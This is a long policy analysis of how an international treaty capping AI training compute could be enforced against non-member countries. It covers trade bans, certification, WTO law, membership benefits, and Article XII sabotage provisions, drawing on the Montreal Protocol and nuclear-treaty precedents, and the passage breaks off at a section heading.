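An AI service run from a data centre abroad reaches its customers over the internet, so it does not pass through customs. To ban the service, a regulator has to order internet providers to block it, app stores to remove it and banks to refuse payments to it. Determined individuals can get round a block, but organisations such as hospitals and banks mostly won't try, so a foreign developer could lose most of its business customers under a ban.

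Deciding which AI services are foreign is hard. In January 2025 Italy's data-protection authority ordered a block on DeepSeek's chatbot over its handling of personal data. But DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1 model, and Microsoft began offering R1 from its own cloud the same week. A ban based on the location of the server would miss copies like Microsoft's. A ban based on where the developer trained the model would cover them, but regulators could not tell from a model's answers where it was trained. They would need training records, and a dishonest seller could present a foreign model as its own.

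Physical inputs pass through customs. Apart from chips and chip-making equipment, which the export bans cover, they include chemicals, silicon wafers, transformers, cooling equipment and backup generators. Nearly all of these have other uses. The third country's data centre needs about 100 megawatts of power and a few cooling towers, and a factory might need the same. Customs officers could check the declared buyer and quantity, but not where a transformer ended up.

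Export finance is easier to control. The Montreal Protocol bars its parties from providing new subsidies, credits, guarantees or insurance for exports that would help non-parties produce the restricted chemicals. An AI agreement could bar the same support for exports to data centres in non-parties, and each finance ministry would only have to check its own export-credit agency.

### Certifying countries

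*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a broader ban that depends on how well a country regulates AI. An International AI Organization would examine each country's laws and its ability to enforce them, and certify those that met international standards. The standards might require licences for models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, for the companies that train them and for data centres with more than 1,000 AI chips. Certified countries would then refuse goods made using AI from an uncertified country at any point in the supply chain.

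Adopting this import ban could be a condition of certification. Punishing an outsider normally takes political will, and each government would rather leave the job to others. Under this rule, governments would enforce the ban by default, and any that wanted an exception would have to persuade the others to change the rules. Trager and colleagues concede that others might follow if a very large market left the scheme. GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a shorter account of the plan, suggests that a few major countries could start it.

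The plan uses an approach from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well governments oversee their airlines, and the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar the airlines of a country whose oversight falls short. Such a ban is easy to enforce because every airliner has a registered nationality.

Goods made with AI carry no mark that shows it. A regulator could require a phone maker to declare which AI model is installed on a phone, and could inspect the software. But if a drug company used a foreign model to find a molecule, nothing in the pill would show it. The evidence would be in the records of the company and its suppliers. Auditors already follow certified timber through every firm that handles it, but AI tools are much harder to follow. If a carmaker has 100 suppliers, and each independently has a 95 percent chance of recording its AI tools correctly,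 the chance that all the records are correct is about 0.6 percent.

The plan also leaves out military and intelligence projects, so a country could keep its certificate while its army trained a model above the cap. An agreement that used certification to support a compute limit would have to cover these projects.

Certification schemes have changed national laws. The Financial Action Task Force, which lists countries with weak rules against money laundering, reported that compliance with its recommendations rose from 36 percent in 2012 to 76 percent in 2022. Trager and colleagues note that the task force's effect on money laundering itself is hard to assess. They cite a 2022 review led by Steven Hoffman, which found that treaties enforced through trade or finance were the most likely to achieve their aims.

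### The Montreal Protocol

The parties to the Montreal Protocol had to decide how far to extend a trade ban along the supply chain. The current rules are in UNEP's *Article 4*, the text published by the United Nations Environment Programme. For the original list of chemicals, they set this timetable:

| Trade with non-parties | What parties had to do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Imports of the chemicals | Ban them | 1 January 1990 |
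| Exports of the chemicals | Ban them | 1 January 1993 |
| Imports of products containing the chemicals | List the products, then ban them within a year of the list taking effect | List due by 1 January 1992 |
| Imports of products made with the chemicals but not containing them | Decide whether a ban was feasible | 1 January 1994 |

The 1987 version of UNEP's *Article 4* applied the export ban only to developing countries that had joined, and a later amendment extended it to all parties. Amendments also added newer chemicals, each with its own dates. A country that has not accepted the limits on one of these chemicals counts as a non-party for that chemical, even if it has accepted the limits on all the others. An AI agreement could use the same rule when it lowers its cap, so a member that rejected the new limit would lose some of its trading rights.

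The parties to the Montreal Protocol listed products containing ozone-depleting chemicals, including refrigerators, car air conditioners, aerosols, fire extinguishers and insulation boards. A party that objected to the list did not have to apply it. Customs officers could identify these goods by type and examine the coolant or propellant. Trade in the chemicals themselves requires import and export licences (WTO, *Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer*), so officers can check the paperwork.

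The parties never banned products that were made with the chemicals but did not contain them. Electronics factories, for example, used the solvent CFC-113 to clean circuit boards, and because it evaporated afterwards, a board cleaned with it looked much like one cleaned with water. In UNEP's *Decision V/17*, from 1993, the parties concluded that a ban on such products was "not feasible" at that stage and asked their technical panel to keep reviewing the question. A ban on goods made with AI would face the same difficulty on a far larger scale, since nearly every industry can use AI.

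Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol also has an exemption that drafters of an AI agreement should copy. Parties may trade with a non-party if a meeting of the parties finds that it complies fully with the limits and has submitted the data to prove it. A country that objects to signing for political reasons can therefore keep trading if it follows the rules.

The trade rules probably helped persuade countries to join. By 1997, 163 countries had ratified the protocol, according to the OECD, and every UN member has since joined. Barrett (2008) argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that the threat of losing trade was enough to change countries' behaviour and that the parties never had to carry it out. South Korea is the usual example. It had been expanding its production of the chemicals, but it also exported cars and electronics to members, and it joined in 1992.

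The effect of the Montreal Protocol's trade rules is hard to separate from other influences. In 1990 the parties agreed to set up a fund for developing countries' compliance costs, and China and India joined soon afterwards. The companies that made the ozone-depleting chemicals were also well placed to sell the replacements. An AI agreement would lack that advantage, because frontier developers have no substitute product that would let them keep the same business.

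### The Kimberley Process

Governments started the Kimberley Process in 2003 to keep rebel groups from financing wars with diamonds. Its participants trade rough diamonds only with one another. Each shipment must travel in a sealed container with a government certificate, and governments exchange trade and production statistics, which can expose cheating. In 2004 the scheme removed the Republic of Congo, which was exporting far more diamonds than it could account for, and readmitted it three years later.

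The Kimberley Process certificate covers only rough diamonds. Polished stones can cross borders without one, so smugglers can sell a diamond openly once a workshop has agreed to polish it. The scheme also defines conflict diamonds as those that finance rebel movements, which excludes diamonds that finance violence by governments.

The closest AI equivalent to rough diamond certificates would be a certificate for each large commercial model, stating where its developer trained it and with how much compute. There are few enough large models that regulators could check each one, which they could not do for millions of products. But model weights are harder to stop at a border than diamonds, because anyone with a copy can send them abroad in minutes. The certificate would therefore work only where a company sells a model openly and wants to keep its customers.

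### When a trade threat is credible

A trade threat can bring in a reluctant country only if it is costly to the target and credible, meaning that the members would really carry it out. Barrett points out that more severe punishments are usually less credible. The Montreal Protocol's threat to ban imports of ozone-depleting chemicals from outsiders was credible because the ban protected the members' own efforts. Without it, members' production cuts would have shifted business to outsiders still selling the chemicals, and the ozone layer would have gained little.

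The credibility of a threatened trade restriction also depends on whom it would hurt. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled against them. The European Union prepared retaliatory tariffs on politically sensitive goods such as Florida citrus fruit, and President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs before the retaliatory tariffs took effect.

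A ban on AI services from non-parties is probably credible as long as members' own companies sell something similar, because members lose little by refusing a foreign chatbot that is no better than a domestic one. If a non-party trained a model much more capable than any the members allowed themselves, members' hospitals, banks and perhaps armies would want to use it, and the ban would become harder to maintain.

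The effect of trade restrictions also depends on how many countries have joined the agreement. Barrett (1997), in *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements*, finds that a credible threat to restrict trade with non-parties may sustain full cooperation if the agreement includes a minimum participation clause. Without the clause, a few early members could cut themselves off from most of the world's trade and give others no reason to follow. If enough countries join together, non-parties would be isolated instead, and in the model no country ends up restricting trade.

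Other models are less encouraging. Eichner and Pethig (2015) simulate an embargo threat in a world with two groups of countries that differ in their fuel demand and in the damage they suffer from climate change. Depending on how the groups differ, the embargo can be unnecessary, ineffective or counterproductive. In some cases it would hold a global agreement together, but the members would not want to impose it. Payments among members can sometimes solve this problem.

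Barrett also warns that blunt trade restrictions lack legitimacy if they enforce an unfair agreement, and may provoke a trade war. That is a serious concern for the MIRI draft, because the United States and China would set rules that other countries would have to accept.

### Nordhaus's climate club

*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) uses a model of 15 countries and regions to calculate how large a penalty would have to be to get countries to join a climate agreement. Members of the club agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and put a uniform tariff on all goods from non-members. Each country joins only if it gains by doing so.

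One example uses a carbon price of $25 a tonne and assumes that all the other rich countries have joined. The figures are the yearly effects on the United States:

| Penalty tariff | If the US joins | If the US stays out | Advantage of joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −$1.2 billion | +$7.0 billion | −$8.2 billion |
| 4% | +$35.5 billion | −$8.6 billion | +$44.1 billion |

Without the tariff, the United States does better by staying out of the club. Joining costs it $11.9 billion in emission cuts and saves it $10.7 billion in climate damage. If it stays out, it spends only $0.3 billion on cuts and still avoids $7.3 billion of damage, mostly thanks to other countries. With the tariff, the United States does better by joining, because it would lose $15.6 billion through trade if it stayed out and gain $36.7 billion from imposing the tariff on the remaining outsiders if it joined.

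Nordhaus tested 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff. No country joined at a zero tariff. For carbon prices of up to $25, a 3 percent tariff captured all the possible gains from cooperation, and at $50 a 5 percent tariff captured nearly all. At $100, even a 10 percent tariff did not bring in every country. Many countries preferred the tariff to the cost of cutting emissions, and the penalty for staying out was also smaller with fewer members. Countries where emission cuts would be expensive were the most reluctant to join. The European Union joined in 83 percent of the cases with a tariff, India in 53 percent and South Africa in 45 percent.

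Nordhaus's model assumes that outsiders do not retaliate, which is optimistic. When the United States put tariffs of at least 10 percent on nearly all its trading partners in April 2025, China responded with tariffs of its own. Most other countries tolerated rates well above those in Nordhaus's more successful clubs, so an additional tariff of a few percent might not do much to deter them from staying outside an agreement.

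### A holdout's decision

The same kind of calculation works for the third country with 50,000 chips. Suppose it sells $200 billion of goods and services a year to the parties, and its exporters bear half the cost of any tariff. If the volume of trade stays the same, each percentage point of tariff costs the country $1 billion a year. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, its chips could earn at most about $900 million a year. A 1 percent tariff would therefore make joining the better choice, even if joining meant giving up all of that income.

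A government may want the chips for more than the rent, however. If it hopes to gain a decisive lead over other countries, joining pays only if

tariff × exports × share borne by exporters > income given up + (chance of a decisive lead × yearly value of the lead)

With a lead worth $1 trillion a year, the results are:

| Chance of a decisive lead, as the government sees it | Expected value of staying out | Tariff needed |
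|---|---|---|
| None | $0.9 billion a year | 0.9% |
| 1% | $10.9 billion a year | 11% |
| 10% | $100.9 billion a year | 101% |

The value assigned to the lead is hypothetical, but the pattern does not depend on the exact number. A 101 percent tariff would end much of the trade, so the country would lose less than the formula implies, and no tariff might be high enough to outweigh the lead. A government that shared MIRI's fear of extinction would put a negative value on the lead and would need no tariff to deter it. Trade measures are therefore most useful against governments that regard AI as an ordinary industry and least useful against those that expect to win a race.

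A determined holdout might also bear the tariff for long enough to match today's frontier. The third country would need two and a half years to do so, and a 5 percent tariff would cost it $12.5 billion over that period, more than four times the price of its data centre. That would put off most investors but perhaps not a government with large oil revenues.

A ban on AI services alone would cost the country far less, at most the part of the $900 million that came from customers in member countries. It would have no financial effect on a government laboratory that sold nothing.

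Climate policy tolerates a few holdouts better than AI policy does. If 13 of Nordhaus's 15 regions join, most emissions fall and the other two add only their own, whereas a single AI project could undo everyone else's restraint. Trade pressure can reduce the number of countries the coalition has to watch, but even one remaining holdout could still host such a project.

### World trade law

Malaysia, India, the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Taiwan all belong to the WTO, and an AI agreement they have not joined cannot take away their rights there. For goods, WTO rules require members to treat each other's products equally and generally forbid import bans. For services, members must also treat each other's suppliers equally, but a member owes them market access only in the sectors it has listed. A ban or a higher tariff that applied only to non-parties would probably break these rules unless an exception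 covered it.

The general exceptions allow measures necessary to protect human life or health, provided they do not discriminate arbitrarily or serve as a disguised restriction on trade. WTO judges weigh the importance of the aim, how much the measure contributes to it, how much it restricts trade, and whether a milder alternative is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues think AI controls based on agreed international standards would probably pass, as long as they were effective. A ban on goods merely made with AI might not be effective, since customs officers could not identify the goods.

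The closest precedent is a United States ban on shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that an exception for conserving natural resources could cover the ban, but ruled against the way the United States applied it, because it had demanded essentially its own programme from every country and negotiated seriously with only some of those affected. The United States then began to accept programmes of comparable effect and kept negotiating, and in 2001 it won. An AI coalition would therefore have a stronger legal case if it restricted trade based on countries' safeguards rather than only on whether they had signed the agreement.

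In 2005, the WTO's Appellate Body ruled on a case that Antigua and Barbuda had brought against American bans on online gambling services. It agreed that the bans could be necessary to protect public morals, but found that the United States had not shown that it applied them equally to American companies taking remote bets on horse races. The MIRI draft has a similar weakness because it would let members' companies keep selling services from models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP before the agreement began. A non-party could ask why a ban covered its own model trained with as much compute.

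The WTO's security exception is broader. It lets a country take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests. The United States has long argued that no WTO panel may review that judgment, but panels have rejected this argument. In 2019 a panel found that Russia did face an emergency in international relations and upheld its limits on Ukrainian goods in transit. In 2022 panels rejected the American defence of steel and aluminium tariffs because they did not consider the international tensions cited by the United States serious enough to be such an emergency. A coalition could make a good case for restricting trade with a non-party that was close to training a dangerous model, but would have a poor case if the country had no large cluster.

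A separate provision protects measures that carry out UN Security Council decisions. Agreement between the United States and China would remove two of the five possible vetoes, but Russia, Britain or France could still block a resolution.

A coalition that lost a WTO dispute might face few consequences in practice. The Appellate Body has lacked enough members to hear cases since December 2019, and the United States appealed the steel rulings to it, which left them without effect. A waiver would be a better solution. The WTO granted one for the Kimberley Process in 2003 and has renewed it several times. Nordhaus proposes amending trade law to permit the club's tariffs and forbid retaliation, because a tariff on all of a country's goods is hard to fit into the existing exceptions. A general tariff on countries outside an AI agreement would be similarly hard to fit.

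### Protection for established companies

Trade restrictions could also protect the industry's leading companies. The MIRI draft's cap would already protect OpenAI and Google from new competitors in member countries, and an import ban would shut out foreign competitors too, leaving customers with less choice. The MIRI team's concern for members' profits makes the ban look like ordinary protectionism.

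The reply is that members' companies would be bearing the costs of the limit, and an open market would reward developers who refused to share those costs. Certification also gives a foreign company a way in, since it can sell to members once its government regulates it properly. For countries that could not afford a regulator, Trager and colleagues would have the international organisation monitor companies on request. This answers the objection fairly well for certification. It does not justify a ban on companies from a non-party that already follows the rules, and a drafter can avoid that:

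> Once Parties account for half of world imports, each Party shall prohibit the sale in its territory of AI services based on a model trained in a non-Party with more than 10^24 FLOP after this Agreement was signed. No Party shall provide export credit, guarantees or insurance for AI data centres in non-Parties. Neither restriction applies to a non-Party if it reports the same data as a Party and the technical body finds that it is observing the training limits.

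The United States and China buy only about a quarter of the world's imports, so the restrictions would not start until Europe or several other large markets had joined. The signature date applies equally to companies inside and outside the agreement, because members' companies cannot train new models above the cap either. The clause leaves out goods made with AI because no customs service could identify them.

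## Benefits offered to countries that join

A coalition can attract members with benefits as well as penalise outsiders. The main benefit in the MIRI draft is that members may own and use AI chips under supervision, while the coalition tries to keep chips away from everyone else. The MIRI team has also promised computing time and technical help, but only in non-binding commentary.

### What the texts commit members to

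| Benefit | Source | Operative wording | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owning AI chips | MIRI draft, Article I | "only Parties to the Agreement may" own or operate them | Binding |
| Buying AI chips | MIRI draft, Article VI | "presumption of approval" | Binding, but open to veto |
| Freedom from budget dues | MIRI draft, Article III | "assessed contributions of members of the Executive Council" | Binding |
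| Computing time | MIRI team's commentary | "access to the coalition's computing clusters" | Promised |
| Technical help | MIRI team's commentary | "technical assistance and cost-sharing" | Promised |
| Other members' models | MIRI draft, Article XIII | only "when granted access by the model owner" | No right |
| Protection from coercion | MIRI draft, Article XII | may target "a Party or a non-Party" | No immunity |
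| Benefits of safe AI | Miotti-Wasil draft, Article VII | "collaborate in good-faith" | Binding only as to effort |

The right to buy chips is limited because the technical body must approve every transfer, and the United States and China can each veto its decisions. The Executive Council's production cap could also prevent the manufacture of chips that a member has permission to buy. The draft provides no appeal outside the Council.

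An exemption from dues is worth little. If the technical body cost roughly €400 million a year, about as much as the IAEA's regular budget, and every member paid by the United Nations scale, India would owe about €4.4 million and the smallest states €4,000 each. A member would spend more on finding, guarding and moving its own chips. The MIRI Technical Governance Team wants wealthier members to help poorer ones with such costs, but no article of the proposed agreement requires them to.

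Membership gives a government a way to complain if it believes another member has misused force or sabotage. The accused member must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain its actions within five days. Non-parties have no such procedure. Scher and colleagues also list security as a possible inducement, but the draft contains no promise to defend anyone.

Clare, Manning and Dennis, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, distinguish between sharing resources, access and profits. The MIRI draft's binding articles require none of these, since they mostly let a member keep its own chips and buy more. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests making access to AI technology or computing resources conditional on participation. To do that in the MIRI draft, a drafter would have to move its promises from the commentary into the articles.

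### A rich state building data centres

The right to buy chips would matter most to a country like the United Arab Emirates. Reuters reported in May 2025 that a preliminary deal with the United States could let the UAE import 500,000 of NVIDIA's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for the Emirati company G42. That November, the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy up to 35,000 Blackwell chips, subject to security and reporting conditions.

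At the assumed rent of $2 an hour, the first 200 megawatts of the Abu Dhabi campus could earn up to $3 billion a year, and the full 5 gigawatts up to $74 billion. If the UAE joined, it could not train another model as large as Falcon 180B, but most of the campus could still earn money by running existing models. On these figures, the UAE should join if it cannot buy chips otherwise. But as long as the United States sells it chips under individual licences, it can have them without accepting the cap on training.

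The UAE accepted a similar exchange in a 2009 nuclear agreement with the United States. It gave up uranium enrichment and reprocessing, the two routes to bomb material. A South Korean company then built four reactors at Barakah, which now supply about a quarter of the country's electricity. The agreement also lets the UAE seek new terms if the United States gives another Middle Eastern country a better deal. An AI coalition should expect the UAE and Saudi Arabia to compare their offers in the same way.

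### A large developing country with its own AI plans

India wants chips too, but it also wants to train its own models. Its government rents out about 38,000 AI processors to Indian developers and researchers at subsidised prices. In a joint statement in February 2026, India and the United States promised more trade in AI processors. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Prime Minister Narendra Modi said that governing AI also meant ensuring access for all, especially in the Global South.

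If India joined, it could keep building the 5 gigawatts of data centres that companies have announced there. Its developers could train a model with 32 billion parameters on about 5.2 trillion tokens before reaching the cap. LG trained its South Korean model of that size on 14 trillion tokens.

The inspections would probably be harder for India to accept than the cap. Like Taiwan, India would have to admit Chinese officials to approve its training runs above 10^22 FLOP. Indian and Chinese soldiers fought a deadly border clash in 2020, and India has since banned TikTok and hundreds of other Chinese apps. An Indian government seems very unlikely to give Chinese officials a veto over its national language models.

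India also has reason to think it can benefit from holding out. It has refused for more than five decades to sign the NPT, which it calls discriminatory, but still gained access to nuclear trade. Chips alone would probably not persuade India to join, but a vote on the rules and inspectors from other countries might.

### A small state with little compute

A small state mainly needs money, trained people and models it can use. The right to own thousands of chips has almost no value to a country like Rwanda, which has no use for them yet. African governments meeting in Kigali in April 2025 called for a $60 billion fund to develop AI on the continent. In January 2026 OpenAI and the Gates Foundation announced a $50 million programme to bring AI to African clinics, starting in Rwanda.

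Joining would be a small burden for such a state, because it has few clusters to register and no plans to exceed the cap. But the state would lose the chance to host a data centre for developers who want to avoid inspection. The third country's 50,000 chips could earn $900 million a year, equal to about 6 percent of Rwanda's national income. If the host took a tenth of that in taxes and fees, it would gain $90 million a year.

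The coalition could offer something comparable. If the United States and China set aside 1 percent of their 33 million H100-equivalents, 120 developing countries could each use 2,750. At the same rent, each share would be worth $48 million a year and the whole allocation would be worth $5.8 billion. Setting aside a tenth as much would cost $580 million a year and be politically easier, but it would not compete with the income from a large data centre.

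Clinics and schools would gain more from a working AI model than from chips alone. The coalition could require members' companies to sell access to approved models at cost. Companies would resist, though Scholefield and colleagues cite a suggestion that benefit sharing may appeal to leading countries that want a larger share of the world market.

### How the Montreal Protocol paid for membership

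The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries money and extra time to comply. A developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the original controlled chemicals per person each year could delay its obligations by ten years. Under the later timetable, rich countries had to stop using chlorofluorocarbons by 1996 and developing countries by 2010.

A ten-year delay would make a training limit ineffective, since the third country could match today's frontier in two and a half years. An AI agreement could still give poor countries extra time for lower-risk duties, such as registering clusters of fewer than 100 chips, but the training limit should apply from the first day.

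The money comes from the Multilateral Fund, which rich countries set up in 1991 to pay the agreed extra costs of compliance. They budgeted $160 million for the first three years and agreed to add $80 million if China and India joined. The fund's budgets since then add up to $6.2 billion, but that total counts some money twice because unspent money carries over into the next budget. For example, the $965 million budget for 2024–26 includes only $525.6 million in new contributions, or $175.2 million a year, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

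The fund has continued to pay for new obligations. Under the Kigali Amendment of 2016, countries are reducing their use of hydrofluorocarbons, gases that warm the climate. The fund has approved $174.5 million for the first stage of plans in 91 countries, an average of about $1.9 million each, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). Almost all parties have met their initial targets, and developing countries' production and use of the gases began to fall in 2023.

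But recipients have to negotiate for the money every three years. The protocol's expert panel estimated that $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion would be needed for 2027–29, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). Governments meeting in Kigali last month approved $695 million, EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reports. That is 41 to 57 percent of the estimate. If all of it is new money, rich countries will still pay about a third more than in 2024–26.

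Two of the protocol's rules would suit an AI agreement. Under the first, a developing country that cannot comply because promised help has not arrived may notify the other parties, who cannot start proceedings against it until they have decided what to do. Under the second, the fund's executive committee has seven members from developing countries and seven from other countries. If they cannot agree, a decision needs a two-thirds majority overall and a majority in each group, so donors cannot set the terms alone.

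### The nuclear bargain

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge for that purpose. Article VI commits every party, including the five recognised nuclear powers, to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

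The IAEA's statute requires it both to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity and to prevent the military use of its help. Belfield would give an AI agency the same two tasks, with the benefits including training for specialists and computing infrastructure. But the IAEA pays for inspections mainly from compulsory dues and for technical help mainly from voluntary contributions, and developing countries have complained for decades that this makes funding for the help less secure. An AI agreement could avoid this problem by paying for both from one compulsory budget.

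Countries without nuclear weapons have a larger complaint about disarmament. The world's arsenals have shrunk from about 70,000 warheads in the 1980s to about 12,000, but none of the five powers has given up its weapons. The treaty's review conferences in 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed text. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons. Suppliers have also tightened their rules on selling enrichment technology, and some developing countries see this as a breach of Article IV.

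The NPT has nonetheless kept nearly all its members. It has 191 parties by the usual count, which still includes North Korea, the only country to announce its withdrawal. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) notes that agreements often use benefits to persuade states to stay as well as to join. Security is probably the stronger reason countries stay in the NPT, because each is safer when its neighbours don't have nuclear weapons. A limit on AI would appeal to governments for the same reason only if they feared what their neighbours might train.

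### The objection that two powers would keep their lead

Critics can fairly say that the MIRI draft would preserve the American and Chinese lead by law. Today's largest training runs use about 8,000 times as much computation as the draft would allow for a new model. American and Chinese companies could keep using the models they had already trained, while a new company in Brazil or India could not train one as capable. The American and Chinese governments would also hold most of the world's AI chips and could amend the agreement without anyone else's consent.

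Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, point out that countries already develop and govern AI with unequal power, and that the rivalry between the United States and China shapes who receives AI's benefits. Either country could use computing time to reward its friends, much as both use aid.

Defenders of the draft can reply that the United States and China would accept the same cap as everyone else, whereas the NPT lets five countries keep nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would be giving up its technological lead. Without a cap, the leaders would probably move further ahead of countries with few chips. Every country would also benefit from stopping the leaders if the danger is extinction.

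That is a good argument for a common cap, but it doesn't justify giving two governments control of the budget, the amendments and the chip supply. Scher and colleagues cite the IAEA's Board of Governors as a model for their Council. That board has 35 members, including some elected to represent each region, and normally decides by majority vote.

Each new seat on the MIRI Council would add a veto. Rather than add seats, a drafter could leave the training cap and inspections to the Council and let a wider group decide on benefits. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) goes further, proposing a joint international AI project that would include many states and distribute the gains equitably among them, though some members would have no access to its internal research. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes AI development funds run through the United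 Nations, the World Bank and regional development banks, which would give recipients a source of money outside the Council.

A guaranteed allocation of computing time could be written like this:

> Each Party with more than 1 percent of the world's AI compute shall make 1 percent of its registered capacity available, free of charge, to Parties that each have less than 0.1 percent of the world's AI compute. Recipients may use it to run approved models and to train models with up to 10^22 FLOP. The chips shall remain in the provider's territory. A committee with equal numbers of providers and recipients shall decide how to divide the capacity by a two-thirds majority, and no member shall have a veto.

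This clause would help Rwanda but not India, which has too many chips to qualify and a greater need for a vote. If only the United States, China and small states joined, the United States would supply 88 percent of the computing time, and its consent is doubtful. According to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared in September that AI must stay under human control, and the next day President Trump told the United Nations that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

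Finke notes that a country's reasons for signing may depend heavily on how far ahead the leading country is of the next one. A leading country that is far ahead can offer generous terms without risking its position, but it also has the most to lose by stopping.

### Countries that join, buy chips and leave

Generous benefits could also supply chips to a country that later leaves the agreement. Suppose a new member legally imports 100,000 H100-equivalents a year for three years, with the coalition's approval, and then leaves with all of them. Those 300,000 chips could exceed 10^24 FLOP in under an hour and match the compute of one of today's largest training runs in about ten months.

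The MIRI draft includes safeguards against a country joining to obtain chip-making equipment and then leaving. It has no such safeguards for chips because they are useful for only a few years, but a country that plans to leave may need them for only one year.

Nuclear history supports the concern. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Matthew Fuhrmann found that countries receiving peaceful nuclear assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced security threats. Countries already interested in weapons may seek more assistance, so the link does not prove that the assistance caused the programmes. North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 after the Soviet Union promised it power reactors. It never received them, and it announced its final withdrawal from the treaty in 2003.

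The coalition can reduce the risk by choosing benefits that it can take back:

| Benefit | How the coalition can stop it | What a departing country keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Close the account | Answers it has collected |
| Computing time abroad | Close the account | Small models it has trained |
| Money | Withhold the next payment | Whatever it has bought |
| Chips at home | Recover or disable them | Years of computing |
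| Chip-making equipment | Recover it or stop servicing it | Possibly years of production |

The safest benefits suit Rwanda well. The UAE and India want chips on their own territory, so the coalition would have to accept some risk to recruit them. It could limit that risk by capping each new member's stock of chips until the member had passed several years of inspections. To give the coalition a year's warning, the cap would have to start at about 256,000 H100-equivalents and fall each year. The first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi, with about 170,000 H100-equivalents, would fit under the starting cap, but the full campus would hold about sixteen times the cap. A member could hold a larger stock only under enforceable terms for surrendering or disabling the chips if it withdrew.

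## Coercive measures against unregistered clusters

A country may refuse the benefits, accept the trade penalties and continue training. Article XII of the MIRI draft would then let members take "protective action", which means sabotaging, seizing or destroying the country's chips. Any member may act alone. The Executive Council reviews each action but does not have to approve it first.

### What Article XII allows

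| Question | What the article provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Who may act? | Any member | Whether the others have a say beforehand |
| On what evidence? | "Credible evidence" that a state or other actor is trying to build superintelligence, or is about to | Who judges the evidence |
| What comes first? | Trade or economic sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans, an appeal to the UN Security Council | What counts as an emergency, when members may skip these |
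| What may the member do? | Sabotage by cyber operation, seizure of clusters, military action against AI hardware | Whether it must try the milder of these first |
| What must it publish? | Its purpose, its targets, its conditions for stopping and a promise to stop | How long it may delay for security reasons |
| When must it stop? | When the coalition certifies that the activity has ceased, when the target verifiably gives up or destroys the chips, or when the acting member decides the threat has passed | Any fixed time limit |
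| Who reviews the action? | The Executive Council | How it could rule against one of its own members |

A challenge inspection needs the Executive Council's advance approval, but an air strike does not. Because the Council decides by consensus, the United States or China could block a finding that its own strike was unnecessary. A smaller member could not block such a finding, and the penalties could include extra monitoring, the loss of its AI hardware or sanctions.

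The evidence test is easier to meet than it appears, because under the presumption in Article II, evidence of a run above 10^24 FLOP could be enough. A member could even argue that a finished but idle data centre showed an intention to train imminently.

The MIRI Technical Governance Team describes a gradual escalation from sanctions to cyber operations and then to seizing or disabling hardware. The article itself lists the forceful measures without ranking them. It calls them a last resort, but the cap is so low that a member could describe almost any run as "time-sensitive".

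Scher and colleagues acknowledge that similar agreements often leave such threats unstated. They state the threats explicitly because they consider deterrence essential to the agreement, and because written conditions may help prevent abuse. The article forbids annexation, permanent occupation and the use of protective action as a pretext for regime change.

### Threats of sabotage without a treaty

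*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that great powers will threaten each other's AI projects even without a treaty. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state made an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first covertly, then with open cyberattacks, and as a last resort with physical attacks on data centres. Each state holds back because it expects this response. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang deny that they are advocating attacks, and they distrust a negotiated moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities it would ban.

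MAIM has no members, no cap and no council, so a country can face its threats without having signed anything. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that such a system is stable only if each side can see the other's projects and sabotage them. The United States and China might meet that condition. A small country could neither see nor sabotage a great power's projects, so MAIM would only be a means of coercing it.

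Critics doubt that the scheme would work even between great powers. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, compares it with nuclear deterrence on clarity of red lines, visibility, attribution and retaliation. A missile launch is hard to mistake, whereas AI progress is gradual and partly hidden. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* likewise argues that rivals would struggle to tell when to act. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* concludes that the scheme as proposed is unlikely to be effective or stable. The scheme would need a level of capability at which rivals could detect and interrupt development before anyone built a system smarter than humans.

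Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, treats MAIM as an example of the hype about AI's effect on military strategy. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more sympathetic but warns that if developers learned to protect their projects against cyberattack and covert sabotage, missiles would be the only threat left.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that the right measures could turn this impulse into stable deterrence. The MIRI draft includes some of those measures for its members, namely a numerical limit and inspections to check it. It does much less to stabilize deterrence with non-parties, which have accepted neither.

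### The law on force

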